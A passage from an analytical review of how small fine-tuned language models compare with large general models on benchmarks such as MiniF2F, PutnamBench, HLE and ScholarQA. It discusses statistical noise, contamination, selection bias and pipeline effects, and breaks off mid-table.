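The last column is the lead multiplied by 244, the number of test problems. At 32 attempts, that is 0.022 × 244 = 5.4, or about five problems. One of those five could come from a difference in the test, because Ren and colleagues corrected one test problem in the version of MiniF2F that both teams started from.

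Both scores at 32 attempts have a margin of ±0.6 points from repeated runs, so rerunning the test would probably not reverse the order, but a different set of 244 problems might. The 8B solved five more problems than the 671B. In the most favourable case for the 8B, it solved everything the 671B solved plus five more. If the provers were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same prover one time in 16. If the 8B instead solved 15 problems that the 671B missed, and missed 10 that the 671B solved, equally good provers would produce a gap of five or more about 42% of the time.

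Provers of different sizes solve different problems. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, Ren and colleagues' 7B prover solved 23 problems without written-out reasoning, and their 671B prover solved 49 with it. The smaller model's 23 included 13 that the larger one missed, apparently because the smaller model often used a technique for counting finite sets that was absent from the larger model's proofs.

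The MiniF2F scores are therefore good evidence that the 8B prover is about as strong as the 671B on such problems, but only weak evidence that it is stronger. Matching a prover 84 times its size is still striking. Lin and colleagues' 32B prover gives firmer support to the claim that their training recipe is better than DeepSeek's. It solved 43 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts at each, against 22 for the 671B, although later systems have solved far more than either.

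MiniF2F can now barely distinguish between strong provers. *Gödel's Poetry* cites a score of 99.2% for Hilbert, which combines a general model with a specialised prover. That score leaves about two problems unsolved.

### A neuroscience model and the graph behind its questions

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, trained Qwen3-14B on material from one textbook and compared it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that they describe as having multiple trillion parameters.

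Their training material came from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two things by a relation. For example, the substantia nigra, a brain region, produces dopamine. Qwen3-14B extracted an initial set of facts from the textbook. Two other models judged each one, and the researchers kept the 6,157 that both accepted and discarded 1,843. A small graph model then proposed further facts, which went through the same check. The final graph has 19,755 facts.

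Facts that share a term form a path. For example, the substantia nigra produces dopamine, dopamine inhibits the striatum, and the striatum regulates the motor cortex, which makes a path of three steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned paths into multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning. Stephen and Jha fine-tuned their model on questions with one or two steps and then applied reinforcement learning to 5,000 more two-step questions. A wrong answer lost 1 point, and a correct answer earned 1 point plus up to 0.8 more if the model's reasoning mentioned the concepts on the path.

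The test had 1,000 questions for each of three longer path lengths. The scores are percentages.

| | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 88.7 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

At three steps, the trained model answered 38 more questions correctly than Gemini. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and the other two columns are consistent with this result. The statistical evidence for this win is much stronger than for the one on MiniF2F.

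The win is also narrower because the training and test questions came from the same graph. The test questions required longer chains of facts, but the small model, unlike Gemini, had been trained on questions built from the same facts. The graph also determines which answers count as correct. Where it contains an error or a debatable link, the small model has learned the graph's version, and Gemini loses a point for giving a different answer.

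Stephen and Jha acknowledge much of this. They expect a frontier model would score higher after similar training, and note that they tested only multiple-choice questions from a single textbook's graph. A useful further test would be to give Gemini the relevant facts in its prompt. If it then matched the small model, the small model's advantage would come mostly from having learned the facts in the graph.

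The gap between the two models widens from 3.8 points at three steps to 5.8 at five. Stephen and Jha explain this by assuming that each extra step has the same chance p of going wrong, so that accuracy is multiplied by 1 − p per step. Their fit gives p = 2.8% for Gemini and 1.5% for the small model, and they conclude that the small model chains facts more reliably. But longer paths also depend on more of the graph's particular links, which would produce the same pattern.

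Stephen and Jha print only one example of the model's reasoning, and it doesn't settle whether the model follows the graph. The question describes mice that lose fine motor control after researchers silence certain neurons. Stephen and Jha say the model follows the graph from those neurons through the cerebellum to the answer. But the printed reasoning never mentions the cerebellum, and most of it rules out the other three options, a strategy that multiple-choice questions allow. They say a systematic study of how often the reasoning follows the graph is still to come.

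### Geology and the choice of rival

In *Geo-Expert*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on 11,518 questions and answers drawn from five geology textbooks. DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the answers. Training the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, took a little over two hours on one consumer graphics card. GPT-4o then graded answers to 387 test questions on a scale from 0 to 10, using reference answers written by experts.

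| Model | Geology training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 7.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 6.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 6.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | 6.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | no | 5.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 5.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 4.63 |
| GLM-4-9B | no | 4.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 4.12 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that their 8B model beats GPT-4o and a 70B generalist, Llama, but it loses to GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Llama came last, 0.51 points behind Qwen3-8B before its geology training. Training added 1.64 points, which brought the lead over Llama to 2.15.

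The selection of questions also favoured the trained 8B model. Guo and colleagues began with 2,591 questions from the same textbooks that supplied the training data. The trained 8B and DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them, and another general model scored both sets of answers. The researchers kept only questions on which the two scores differed by at most four points out of ten. This removed questions on which DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead and left those where, in their words, a strong generalist "no longer has a decisive margin". Elsewhere they describe the chosen questions as ones that general models fail and domain-trained models answer well, which would favour the 8B model even more.

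Guo and colleagues acknowledge the bias and took some steps to reduce it. Geology professors reviewed the 387 questions and rewrote some. The trained 27B and 32B models were not used to select the questions, and they improved by similar amounts, so the training very likely helped. It is much less clear how the 8B would rank on a random sample of geology questions.

Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to assume that questions are about geology, rather than from better geological reasoning. One test question asks what polyphase deformation is. An untrained model suggested the term might come from materials science or computer graphics, gave a general answer and scored 0. GPT-4o treated a question about the thickening of a wedge as an engineering question and recommended carbon-fibre reinforcement. Neither question mentions geology. Training on thousands of geology questions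 teaches a model to assume the subject, but one sentence in the prompt might do the same, and Guo and colleagues report no test of that.

### Test questions in the training data

A model can also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked Qwen and Llama models for this by giving each model the first 60% of a problem's text and letting it continue. If a model reproduces the remaining 40% word for word, the problem was very probably in its training data. The table gives the percentage of problems each model completed exactly.

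| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests were released after Qwen2.5, and no model could complete their problems. Memorisation therefore explains the high figures far better than skill at guessing how problems end. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems.

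The models in the table are mostly base models, which have had pre-training but little or no training as assistants. The assistant-trained version of Qwen3-8B restored the missing text in only 5.8% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, but it still answered 21.4% of them correctly. The assistant-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 15.0% correctly, so some of the missing text must be easy to guess or unnecessary. Assistant training may make a model less likely to reproduce memorised text without removing that text from its memory. The audit shows that many of these problems were in the Qwen models' training data, but not how many points this adds to an assistant-trained model's score.

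These findings affect several of the comparisons above. Liu and colleagues' high MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B with search probably reflect some memory of the problems, while their Llama scores are less likely to be affected. The 8B prover, the neuroscience model and the geology model all started from Qwen3. More than half of MiniF2F comes from MATH, the source of MATH-500, so Qwen3-8B may have been trained on English solutions to many of its problems. The prover would still have to write a proof that Lean accepts, so remembering an answer would help much less than on MATH-500. Remembering an argument could help more, though, and the DeepSeek prover may have had the same advantage. Wu and colleagues tested neither DeepSeek's models nor problems in Lean.

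Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, and Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same random rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

Part of the apparent gain came from the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard wrapper that marks a user's message, and 72.2% without it. A study that uses the lower score as its baseline can report a gain of about 20 points when the model has only adapted to the wrapper.

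Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to a limit in the training algorithm. To keep training stable, the algorithm restricts how far a token's probability can move in one update, typically to within 20% of its old value. With random rewards, the pushes inside that range cancel out on average. The average push is upwards below the range and downwards above it. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so either push can occur. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already considers very likely, including the right answer to a memorised problem. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how this kind of training activates memorised shortcuts.

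As a control, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved its results steadily. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on expressions with five operations that faded on expressions with ten. Rewarding wrong answers caused performance to collapse.

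The control is imperfect because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its newness, and these runs gave partial credit for close answers. New competition problems would have made a cleaner test. Still, taken with those from the shortened problems, the results make memorisation the most likely reason that random rewards worked. They also show that correct rewards can teach a model something it did not already know.

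### Seeds, settings and hardware

Scores also vary when the model stays the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured this variation in nine reasoning models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. It used MATH-500 and two much smaller tests, the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and 40 problems from AMC 2023.

A language model picks each token partly at random. The seed is a number that fixes those random choices. Temperature controls how random they are, and a setting called top-p limits them to the more probable tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied all three and ran the same models on five computer clusters.

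| What changed | Largest reported change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 |
| Temperature | 15 |
| Top-p | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |

On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so a 15-point swing is four or five problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten seeds and choosing the best temperature for each model. Across published studies, the number of runs behind an AIME 2024 score ranged from 1 to 64, and the limit on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When a study copies a rival model's score from another paper, the difference in scores may therefore be due as much to the settings as to the models.

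When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but their improvements on AIME 2024 were within the original model's chance variation. Models trained by reinforcement learning also lost much of their advantage on the newer AIME 2025. Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better.

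The neuroscience scores fit that pattern. At three steps, fine-tuning added 7.5 points and reinforcement learning added 2.0. But the finding does not extend to all reinforcement learning. Washbourne and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning raised ZAYA1-8B's score on the 2026 AIME by almost 21 points, well beyond the variation in the table.

Averaging over many attempts removes most of the noise from random seeds but doesn't make up for a small number of problems. A model can consistently outscore another on one year's 30 AIME problems and score lower on the next year's. MiniF2F is better in both respects, with 244 problems and a reported variation of only 0.6 points at 32 attempts, but a five-problem lead is small even there.

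### What a win can establish

A head-to-head score is most useful for choosing between two systems for the kind of problem in the test. Someone with one graphics card who wants to prove competition-level theorems in Lean has good reason to pick the 8B prover. But a developer can't use the score to decide whether to train a small model or a large one, because the large model in the comparison usually had different training for the task or none.

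The geology study does offer some guidance, because Guo and colleagues gave the same material to two sizes of Qwen3.

| | Without geology training | With geology training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.63 | 6.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.00 | 6.82 |

Training added 1.64 points to the 8B model's score and 1.82 to the 32B's. Four times as many parameters added 0.37 points without training and 0.55 with it. Training therefore mattered about three times as much as size, or more, on this test, which explains how a trained 8B can easily beat an untrained 32B. The 32B gained at least as much from training as the 8B, but the comparison is not exact because its training used a higher learning rate and adjusted about six times as many parameters. On these figures, a developer who can afford to run the 32B is better off training that one.

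## Experiments that swap the model or the pipeline

The geology study varied a model's size and training. Experiments on two other systems built on 8-billion-parameter models, OpenScholar and Orchestrator-8B, also varied the pipeline. OpenScholar answers questions about scientific literature, and Orchestrator-8B passes parts of a problem to other models. In both cases the small model gained far more from the pipeline than from its specialised training.

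### How OpenScholar answers a question

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a system that takes a research question, finds relevant passages in published papers and writes a long answer with citations. Most of the team worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and *Nature* published a later version in February 2026. The system works in five steps:

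1. The store holds 45 million open-access papers, cut into about 234 million passages of 250 words. Each passage has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The retriever, a model with 110 million parameters, turns the question into an embedding and picks the 100 passages with the closest embeddings. The pipeline adds more text from a keyword search of the Semantic Scholar database and from a web search limited to academic sites.
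3. The reranker, with 340 million parameters, reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. The pipeline favours highly cited papers, allows at most three passages from one paper and keeps the best ten overall.
4. A language model writes a draft from these passages, followed by up to three comments on its own draft. If a comment concerns missing material, the model also writes a search query and the pipeline retrieves more passages. The model then revises the draft once for each comment.
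5. The same model looks for claims that need a citation and lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages.

Any language model can do the writing in the last two steps. Asai and colleagues tried two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, and OpenScholar-8B, their further-trained version of the smaller Llama.

The training data for OpenScholar-8B came from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers picked 10,000 papers and had the 70B model write questions based on their abstracts, then answer them using the whole pipeline. It compared its first draft with its final answer for each question and kept the better one, which was the first draft about 20% of the time. It also graded the answers, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 4.5 out of 5 for organisation or accuracy. The 8B model learned from complete answers, comments on drafts and revisions. Half of the 130,000 training examples were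 general rather than scientific.

This is distillation from a model about nine times larger. Unusually, the 8B model imitated answers that had already been through self-feedback, so that it would write better answers without the feedback step.

### The grid for OpenScholar

The main test of correctness has 100 computer science questions. Experts listed the ingredients of a good answer to each one, 4.4 on average. A version of GPT-4o then graded the answers. Those ingredients counted for 60% of the score, and general qualities such as length and citations counted for 40%.

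| | No retrieval | Retrieved passages only | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 49.4 |
| OpenScholar-8B | not reported | not reported | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |

The headline claim is that OpenScholar-8B in the full pipeline beats GPT-4o alone by 6.1 points. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the published version, reports the same 6.1% lead and a 5.5% lead over PaperQA2, a literature system built on GPT-4o. The preprint's abstract gives these leads as 5% and 7%, but its results table agrees with the press release, so the later figures are the ones to use.

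Without retrieval, GPT-4o scores 3.1 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the pipeline only to Llama raises its score by 7.5 points, which puts it 4.4 points ahead of GPT-4o before any special training. Training then adds another 1.7 points.

Giving GPT-4o the same pipeline reverses the result. Its score rises by 12.7 points (rounded to 12% in the preprint's abstract), putting it 6.6 points ahead of OpenScholar-8B. GPT-4o gains more from the pipeline than the small model does. The trained 8B model comes within 1.4 points of Llama-3.1-70B, which generated its training data.

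The scoring also penalises a model without a search tool, because it can't look up papers to cite. Of the papers that GPT-4o cited without retrieval, about 79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. OpenScholar-8B cited no invented papers in this test, which is a strength of its pipeline, where the model cites numbered passages that the retriever has already found.

Training has a clearer effect on whether the citations support the text. Asai and colleagues measure this with a score that combines how many claims have a supporting citation and how many citations are relevant and needed. With all three models in the same full pipeline, untrained Llama-3.1-8B scores 42.3, OpenScholar-8B scores 47.9 and GPT-4o scores 39.5. OpenScholar-8B has a larger lead over GPT-4o on neuroscience questions (56.8 against 43.5) but no lead on biomedical questions (50.8 against 51.5).

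The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time. Each cell below gives the correctness score and then the citation score for the computer science questions.

| Part removed | OpenScholar-8B | GPT-4o in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 / 47.9 | 57.7 / 39.5 |
| Reranker | 49.6 / 28.2 | 52.4 / 22.9 |
| Self-feedback | 51.1 / 50.2 | 55.1 / 31.0 |
| Citation check | 49.3 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 30.6 |
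| Special training | 49.4 / 42.3 | not applicable |

With only 100 questions, a difference of a point or two in correctness may be chance, but the reranker's effect on citations is much too large to be chance. Removing the reranker, which has only 340 million parameters, lowers either writer's citation score by 17 to 20 points, probably because the writer then gets less relevant passages.

Self-feedback helps GPT-4o but barely helps OpenScholar-8B. Asai and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of feedback. Another possible explanation is that OpenScholar-8B was trained to imitate answers improved by feedback, so it may already have some of the benefit that feedback would add. Removing feedback from the untrained Llama would help distinguish these explanations.

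The value of the training also depends on how many passages the pipeline supplies. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B did worse with more than ten passages, while OpenScholar-8B maintained its performance with up to 20. With 20 passages, the training would therefore appear to matter more than it does in the table.

### What experts preferred

Asai and colleagues also asked 16 scientists to compare the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers written by other experts, who spent nearly an hour on each.

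| | Expert preferred the system | Tie | Expert preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o in the pipeline | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The pattern matches the automatic scores. The pipeline raises GPT-4o's rate by 38 points, and with the pipeline, GPT-4o is 19 points ahead of the small model.

The experts' detailed ratings suggest that retrieval supplies most of the coverage of a topic but doesn't make a small model a better writer. For coverage, OpenScholar-8B scored 4.3 out of 5 and GPT-4o in the pipeline scored 4.4, while GPT-4o alone scored 4.1. For organisation, GPT-4o scored 4.6 alone and 4.5 in the pipeline, while OpenScholar-8B scored 3.8.

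Experts may have preferred the systems' answers partly because they were at least twice as long as the human ones. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of its pipeline answers to about the length of the human answers. Experts rated the shortened answers as good as or better than the human ones in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. The researchers did not repeat the check with OpenScholar-8B, whose narrower win could be more sensitive to length.

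### DR Tulu and newer generalists

The GPT-4o in these tests dates from May 2024, so it was nearly two years old when *Nature* published the paper. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes DR Tulu as the continuation of OpenScholar. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out the research itself. OpenScholar's pipeline follows a fixed order of steps, whereas DR Tulu-8B chooses what to look up, which tool to use and when to stop. It can make up to ten calls to its tools, which are a web search, a page reader and a search over scientific papers.

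Supervised fine-tuning came first, on 16,000 research sessions that GPT-5 had carried out with the same kind of tools. Reinforcement learning followed, on about 9,000 questions. Long answers have no automatic checker, so the researchers scored them against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each question. A judge model gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and

score = (sum of weight × mark) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

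For most questions, GPT-4.1 wrote the initial criteria after a web search. During training it also compared the model's latest answers and added criteria that captured their strengths or faults. For example, copying sources word for word could become a criterion with a negative weight. The system dropped criteria on which every answer got the same mark, because they could not be used to teach the model which answers were better. Training without these updates gave scores up to 2 points lower.

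The table gives average scores over four benchmarks of long research answers in science, health and general topics.

| Model | Pipeline | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | passages retrieved in the standard way | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DR Tulu's tools | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | DR Tulu's tools | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu-8B, after reinforcement learning as well | DR Tulu's tools | 65.6 |
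| GPT-5 | DR Tulu's tools | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | its own search | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | its own search | 57.0 |

Training matters far more for DR Tulu than it did for OpenScholar. The untrained model does worse when it runs its own searches than when a simple pipeline supplies the passages, and training adds 33.7 points. DR Tulu-8B beats GPT-5 by 14.3 points when both use DR Tulu's tools, so it passes the swap test that OpenScholar-8B fails.

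But GPT-5 gains 14.5 points when it uses its own search instead, which brings it level with DR Tulu-8B. Its low score with DR Tulu's tools shows that this pipeline suits it badly, whereas DR Tulu-8B was trained for it. Swapping a large model into another model's pipeline can understate the large model's ability, so it helps to test it in its best available pipeline too.

Even the tie depends on one benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to OpenScholar's computer science test. DR Tulu-8B scores 88.3 on it, against 74.8 for GPT-5 with its own search. GPT-5 leads on the other three benchmarks by 2.5 to 6.7 points, although two of its scores come from samples of 100 questions. ScholarQA-CS2 gives credit for precise citations, and DR Tulu-8B cites the exact passage, while most commercial systems give only a web address. Some of DR Tulu-8B's training questions also came from people using OpenScholar.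 On 47 new questions about genetic diseases, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered more of the facts experts had marked as correct than DR Tulu-8B did.

Larger models helped produce DR Tulu-8B, but they probably don't account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. When Qwen3-8B itself wrote the criteria and judged the answers, 1,000 steps of training added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT-4.1 models did both. The fine-tuning stage did depend on GPT-5, and skipping that stage led to worse results.

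The comparison includes no generalist newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, so it doesn't show how DR Tulu-8B would perform against the large models of 2026. Newer generalists are not always better at this work. On SciArena, where researchers voted on pairs of cited answers without knowing which model wrote them, Ai2 found that OpenAI's o3 finished ahead of the later GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Ai2's *AstaBench* reports that the three best specialised tools scored about 85% or higher on ScholarQA-CS2, so DR Tulu-8B's 88.3 is in line with the leaders.

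Better models can also make parts of a pipeline unnecessary. The company Edison Scientific has a newer literature agent, and says in *Edison Literature Agent* that modern models no longer need PaperQA2's tightly constrained procedure for producing answers. The company is judging its own products, but its view fits the DR Tulu results, where a trained model did well without a fixed sequence of steps.

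The small system's clearest advantage is cost. Shao and colleagues estimate that each ScholarQA-CS2 question costs about $0.002 with DR Tulu-8B and $1.80 with OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's system averages 64.9 over the four benchmarks.

### How Orchestrator-8B learned to delegate

Unlike OpenScholar and DR Tulu, Orchestrator-8B uses models larger than the writer when it answers a question. Its basic tools are web search, search over a local document index, and a Python interpreter. It can also call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B as general-purpose models, two Qwen models for mathematics, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for code. For up to 50 turns, it reasons about the problem, calls a tool and reads the reply.

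Su and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, low cost, short waiting time and use of the tools that the user prefers. GPT-5 served as the judge of whether an answer was correct. For each attempt, the researchers recorded its correctness, cost and time and the number of calls to each tool. They rescaled each quantity so that the best value in a batch of attempts became 1 and the worst became 0, apart from the call counts, where the most calls became 1. The reward is then

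R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … for a correct answer, and R = 0 for a wrong one,

where each m is a rescaled quantity and each p, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the user gives it.

Suppose a user gives correctness and cost a weight of 1 each and everything else a weight of 0. Three attempts at a problem cost 10, 20 and 30 cents, and the 20-cent attempt is wrong. The 10-cent attempt earns 1 for correctness and 1 for cost, the 30-cent attempt earns 1 for correctness and 0 for cost, and the wrong one earns 0 in total. The training algorithm compares each attempt's total reward with the batch average, which is 1. It makes the 10-cent attempt more likely and the wrong one less likely, and doesn't directly adjust the 30-cent one. A wrong answer earns nothing however cheap it is, so the model can't earn reward by giving up early.

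Each training example offered a random subset of the tools at varying prices, so that the model would not learn to call the same tool every time. Sources differ on how much data was used. Su and colleagues list about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten domains, which they used alongside an existing dataset, while NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts. The larger number may describe the full dataset that the team built, and the smaller ones the part that it used.

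### Splitting up the score

Su and colleagues tested the system on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FRAMES and τ²-Bench. FRAMES questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and in τ²-Bench a model helps simulated customers of airlines, shops and telecoms companies. The scores are percentages.

| | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.2 | 24.2 | needs tools |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 |
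| Qwen3-8B with larger models as tools | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B, the same after training | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 |

On HLE, the full pipeline raises Qwen3-8B's score by 27.4 points, with 1.5 from basic tools and 25.9 from access to larger models. Training adds another 6.5 points, so basic tools account for 4% of the total gain, larger models for 76% and training for 19%. The shares on FRAMES are similar, at 4%, 81% and 14%.

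The untrained model reached 30.6 mostly by delegating the work. In a trial on 300 HLE problems with a smaller set of tools, it called GPT-5 in 73% of cases. Its score is higher than that of GPT-5 alone (23.4) but lower than that of GPT-5 with basic tools (35.1), so GPT-5 did better when it managed the work itself than when the untrained 8B model did.

Training changed that, and it affected cost even more than accuracy. The 8B model learned to use cheaper tools when they were good enough. Averaged over the three benchmarks, its calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 per problem to 1.6, while its calls to GPT-5-mini rose from 0.5 to 1.7. Averaged over HLE and FRAMES, the cost per question fell from 27.6 cents to 9.2, and the time fell from 18 minutes to 8.

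GPT-5 did worse on HLE when it could call other models, but delegation does not necessarily hurt a large model. *Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another delegating pipeline on questions that combine text, images, sound and video. A main model divides the task, and other models carry out independent parts at the same time.

| | Single agent with the tools | Delegating pipeline | Delegating pipeline, after training |
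|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 72.8 | not reported |

GPT-5 gained 18.9 points from this pipeline and Qwen3-8B gained 13.8. With an older delegating pipeline, GPT-5 scored only 40.0. The loss in Su and colleagues' experiment therefore probably comes from how GPT-5 used that set of tools. A better-suited pipeline might have kept GPT-5 ahead of Orchestrator-8B.

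### Unfamiliar tools

Su and colleagues also replaced the models in the tool set. The new set included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, o3-mini and several smaller models for code and mathematics, but not GPT-5. The orchestrator received a short written description of each model. Nearly all were new to it, although Gemma-3-27B had appeared in training in a different role. Search and code execution stayed the same.

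| | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, familiar set | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B, familiar set | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar set | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B, unfamiliar set | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 |

The "familiar set" is the one used in the main experiment, and the untrained Qwen3-8B had no practice with either set. Training adds 9.4 points on HLE with the new models, compared with 6.5 with the familiar set, and 38.9 points on FRAMES, compared with 7.4. This is good evidence that the model learned a general skill in choosing and using tools. Orchestrator-8B also outscored GPT-5 on HLE, by 22.0 to 16.4, when each orchestrated the new set.

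Orchestrator-8B still loses 15.1 points on HLE when the tools change, more than twice what training added with the original tools. Its scores seem to follow the strongest model it can call. With GPT-5 available, it scores 2.0 points more on HLE than GPT-5 with basic tools. The strongest model in the new set is probably Claude Opus 4.1, which scores 19.8 with basic tools, and Orchestrator-8B scores 2.2 points more. On τ²-Bench, it leads the same two models by 2.5 and 2.8 points. On FRAMES, it loses only 2.5 points when the tools change. The FRAMES questions depend on finding facts, and the search tools had not changed.

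### Two scores for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench

Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2 on τ²-Bench, 2.5 points above the 77.7 that Su and colleagues measured for GPT-5 with basic tools. OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5 on the same benchmark, which would put Orchestrator-8B 4.0 points behind. Su and colleagues say they could not fully reproduce OpenAI's result because of differences in implementation.

GPT-5's score of 77.7 is the fairer figure for a component swap, because the same team ran both systems under the same conditions. But GPT-5 scored 84.2 in a different setup, and the 6.5-point gap between its two scores is more than twice Orchestrator-8B's lead. The abstract says Orchestrator-8B beats GPT-5 "by a wide margin" on τ²-Bench and FRAMES, which is too strong for measured margins of 2.5 and 2.3 points. The cost saving is better supported, at 10.3 cents per τ²-Bench task against 31.3 for GPT-5.

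### Why the shares depend on the order

The HLE percentages come from adding the parts in one order, and a different order can change them. OpenScholar's grid has all four scores needed to show this. Llama-3.1-8B alone scores 41.9 and GPT-4o in the full pipeline scores 57.7, a difference of 15.8 points.

| Order | Points from the larger model | Points from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model, then add the pipeline | 45.0 − 41.9 = 3.1 | 57.7 − 45.0 = 12.7 |
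| Add the pipeline, then change the model | 57.7 − 49.4 = 8.3 | 49.4 − 41.9 = 7.5 |

The larger model accounts for 20% of the difference when the changes are made in one order and 53% in the other. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 5.2 points because the pipeline raises GPT-4o's score more than the smaller model's, and that extra gain requires both changes. The Shapley value, a common convention, averages over all orders, which gives 5.7 points to the model and 10.1 to the pipeline. This average divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing only one part.

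For Orchestrator-8B, one of the four scores is missing, because Su and colleagues do not report how the trained model does with basic tools only. If that score is x and training comes first, training contributes x − 4.7 points of the 32.4-point rise from 4.7 to 37.1, and access to larger models contributes 37.1 − x. These match the earlier figures of 6.5 and 25.9 only if x is 11.2. Training mostly taught the model to choose among tools, so x could be close to 4.7, and then access to larger models would account for nearly all of the rise.

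The main conclusion holds either way. Access would contribute less than half of the 32.4 points only if x were above 20.9. That is very unlikely, because an 8B model would then be outscoring Claude Opus 4.1 with the same basic tools.

These 8B systems therefore give different evidence about what a small model can do. OpenScholar-8B can score 51.1 without any model larger than 8 billion parameters, provided it has the search tools and the store of papers. DR Tulu-8B needs no larger model either, and much more of its score comes from training. Orchestrator-8B's gain from training measures how well it delegates, and it has no published score for running without larger models.

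## Giving large general models the same tools

OpenScholar's pipeline helped GPT-4o more than it helped the 8B model trained for it. Formal proof allows a larger test of this kind, because a general model can also read Lean's error messages, search its library and try again. Strong provers have solved nearly all of MiniF2F, so most of the evidence comes from *PutnamBench*, a set of 672 Lean problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate mathematics competition.

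### From 47 problems to 672

When the benchmark came out in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), who helped create it, reported that the methods tested had solved only one of its 640 Lean problems. The systems scored since then have had very different budgets.

| Date | System | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
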